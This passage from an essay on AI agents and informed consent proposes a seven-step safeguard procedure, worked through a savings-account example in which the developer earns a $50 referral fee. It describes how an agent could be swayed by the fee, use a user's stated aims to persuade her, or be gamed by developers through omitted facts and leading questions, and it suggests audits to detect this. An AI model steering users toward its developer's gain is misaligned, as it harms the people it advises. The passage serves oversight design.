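The procedure below combines the more promising safeguards. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for each step comes from a different setting. In the table, "direct" means researchers have tested the step itself, and "indirect" means the evidence comes from a related task or measure.

| Step | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what this choice requires the user to know | Indirect | Gaming |
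| 2. Ask for her aims and any initial leaning before advising | Indirect | Gaming |
| 3. Give the best case for each option, including refusal | Direct for medical decision aids, indirect for AI agents | Burden |
| 4. Disclose who benefits and what the system was told to seek | Direct for weakening persuasion, absent for improving choices | Weakens good advice |
| 5. Have her predict the consequences, and correct errors | Direct for teach-back in medicine, absent for AI systems that grade the answers | Paternalism |
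| 6. Make refusal and delay as easy as agreement | Direct for refusal, indirect for delay | Cost of waiting |
| 7. Audit whether choices track aims | Absent | Gaming |

All of this would take the woman several minutes, so an agent should reserve it for the few decisions that need her judgment. Suppose, as before, that the new bank's 4% rate falls to 1% after six months and her own bank would pay 3.5% if she asked. Her rent leaves the checking account on Friday. The agent's developer earns $50 if she opens the new account.

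The list of what she needs to know for this decision is short: the drop to 1%, her own bank's rate, the two days during which she can't reach the money, and the fact that the new bank will hold her personal details. Evidence for such lists is indirect and comes mainly from the consent form that potential trial participants helped to shorten. A developer who writes the list may leave out the drop to 1%. A consumer organization or regulator could instead write standard lists for common decisions, and the agent could add facts about the user, such as when her rent is due.

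**Her aims.** Before recommending anything, the agent asks what the money is for, when she might need it, and whether she already leans one way. She says it is her emergency fund, she hopes not to touch it for at least a year, and she is inclined to leave it alone because moving it sounds like a chore. The system stores her answers where the agent can't edit them. Her answers are also useful for persuading her, as personal details were in the stock-ranking experiment. This risk is hard to remove because the agent needs to know her aims to give suitable advice.

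**The options.** The agent then makes a short case for each of the three options. The new account would earn $200 in the first six months, compared with $175 at her own bank, so it is the better choice if she spends the money by then. Over a year, her own bank would pay $350, compared with $250 from the new account. Leaving the money in checking takes no effort and keeps all of it available for rent and emergencies, but it earns nothing.

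There is good evidence from medical decision aids for setting out options like this, and some more from the neutral assistant in the shopping experiment. Reading three cases takes longer than reading one, and an agent could fill each with too many claims. A limit of two or three claims per option would help. If the agent has a stake in the answer, a separate model should write the case for refusing.

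**Who benefits.** On the same screen, the agent tells her about the $50 and about its instructions, which favor completed transfers. The July experiment gives direct evidence that such a disclosure makes people more skeptical, but not that it helps them choose better. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosure backfired, in some cases because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient, for example, may not want to insult her doctor by seeming suspicious. People probably feel less of this pressure with software, though a friendly agent could create some. The woman can also check the advice against the figures in the three cases, which she couldn't do with a disclosure alone.

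**Her prediction.** The agent asks how much she would earn in a year if she moved the money today. She answers $400, so she has missed the drop in the rate. The agent explains the drop, then asks which account would pay more over eighteen months, which she can't answer by repeating a figure from the screen. She correctly picks her own bank, which would pay about $525, compared with about $300 at the new one.

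Besides the teach-back trials, research on AI advice offers some indirect support. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. As with teach-back, someone other than the agent should grade the answers.

The woman could also object that it is her money and that no bank makes her pass a test before a withdrawal. She would be right, so a wrong answer should lead to an explanation, not a locked account. If she gets the second question wrong too, the agent can tell her plainly what she seems to have missed, offer her a person to talk to, and let her proceed if she knows roughly what she could lose. For her retirement fund, the agent could reasonably insist that she talk to a person first.

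**The buttons.** She sees equally prominent buttons for each account, for leaving the money where it is, and for deciding next week. If she refuses, the agent doesn't raise the subject again unless the facts change. The cookie-banner experiment, in which hiding the opt-out button raised consent, directly supports making refusal easy. The evidence for offering a delay is weaker. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends slowing people down at critical points, but its example is an extra click, which is a much shorter delay than a week. Waiting a week would cost her only about $7 in lost interest at her own bank's rate, but some offers expire. When one does, the agent should give her the deadline and a link to the bank's own terms so that she can check it.

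She chooses her own bank's account. The developer loses its $50, and if it counts only completed transfers, it will record the conversation as a failure.

**The audit.** An outside auditor compares the aims that users stated at the start with what they eventually chose. The auditor can calculate d′, as in the invented example of two assistants, but this requires a lot of data. With 500 users in each group instead of 50, the standard error for assistant A would fall from about 0.4 to about 0.12.

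Researchers have measures that compare a person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds limited research on whether these measures are valid across fields. The measures also require a correct answer to compare decisions with. For example, an auditor can work out which account suits someone who wants to leave her money untouched for a year, but not which one suits someone who wants peace of mind.

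For such cases, the auditor can change a detail that shouldn't matter. If the agent recommends the new bank more often when the referral fee rises from $0 to $50, the fee is influencing its advice, whatever the users wanted. A developer could still game the first test by asking users about their aims in a leading way. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Would you like your money to work harder?", and their approvals would then seem to match their aims. The auditor should therefore write the question about aims too.
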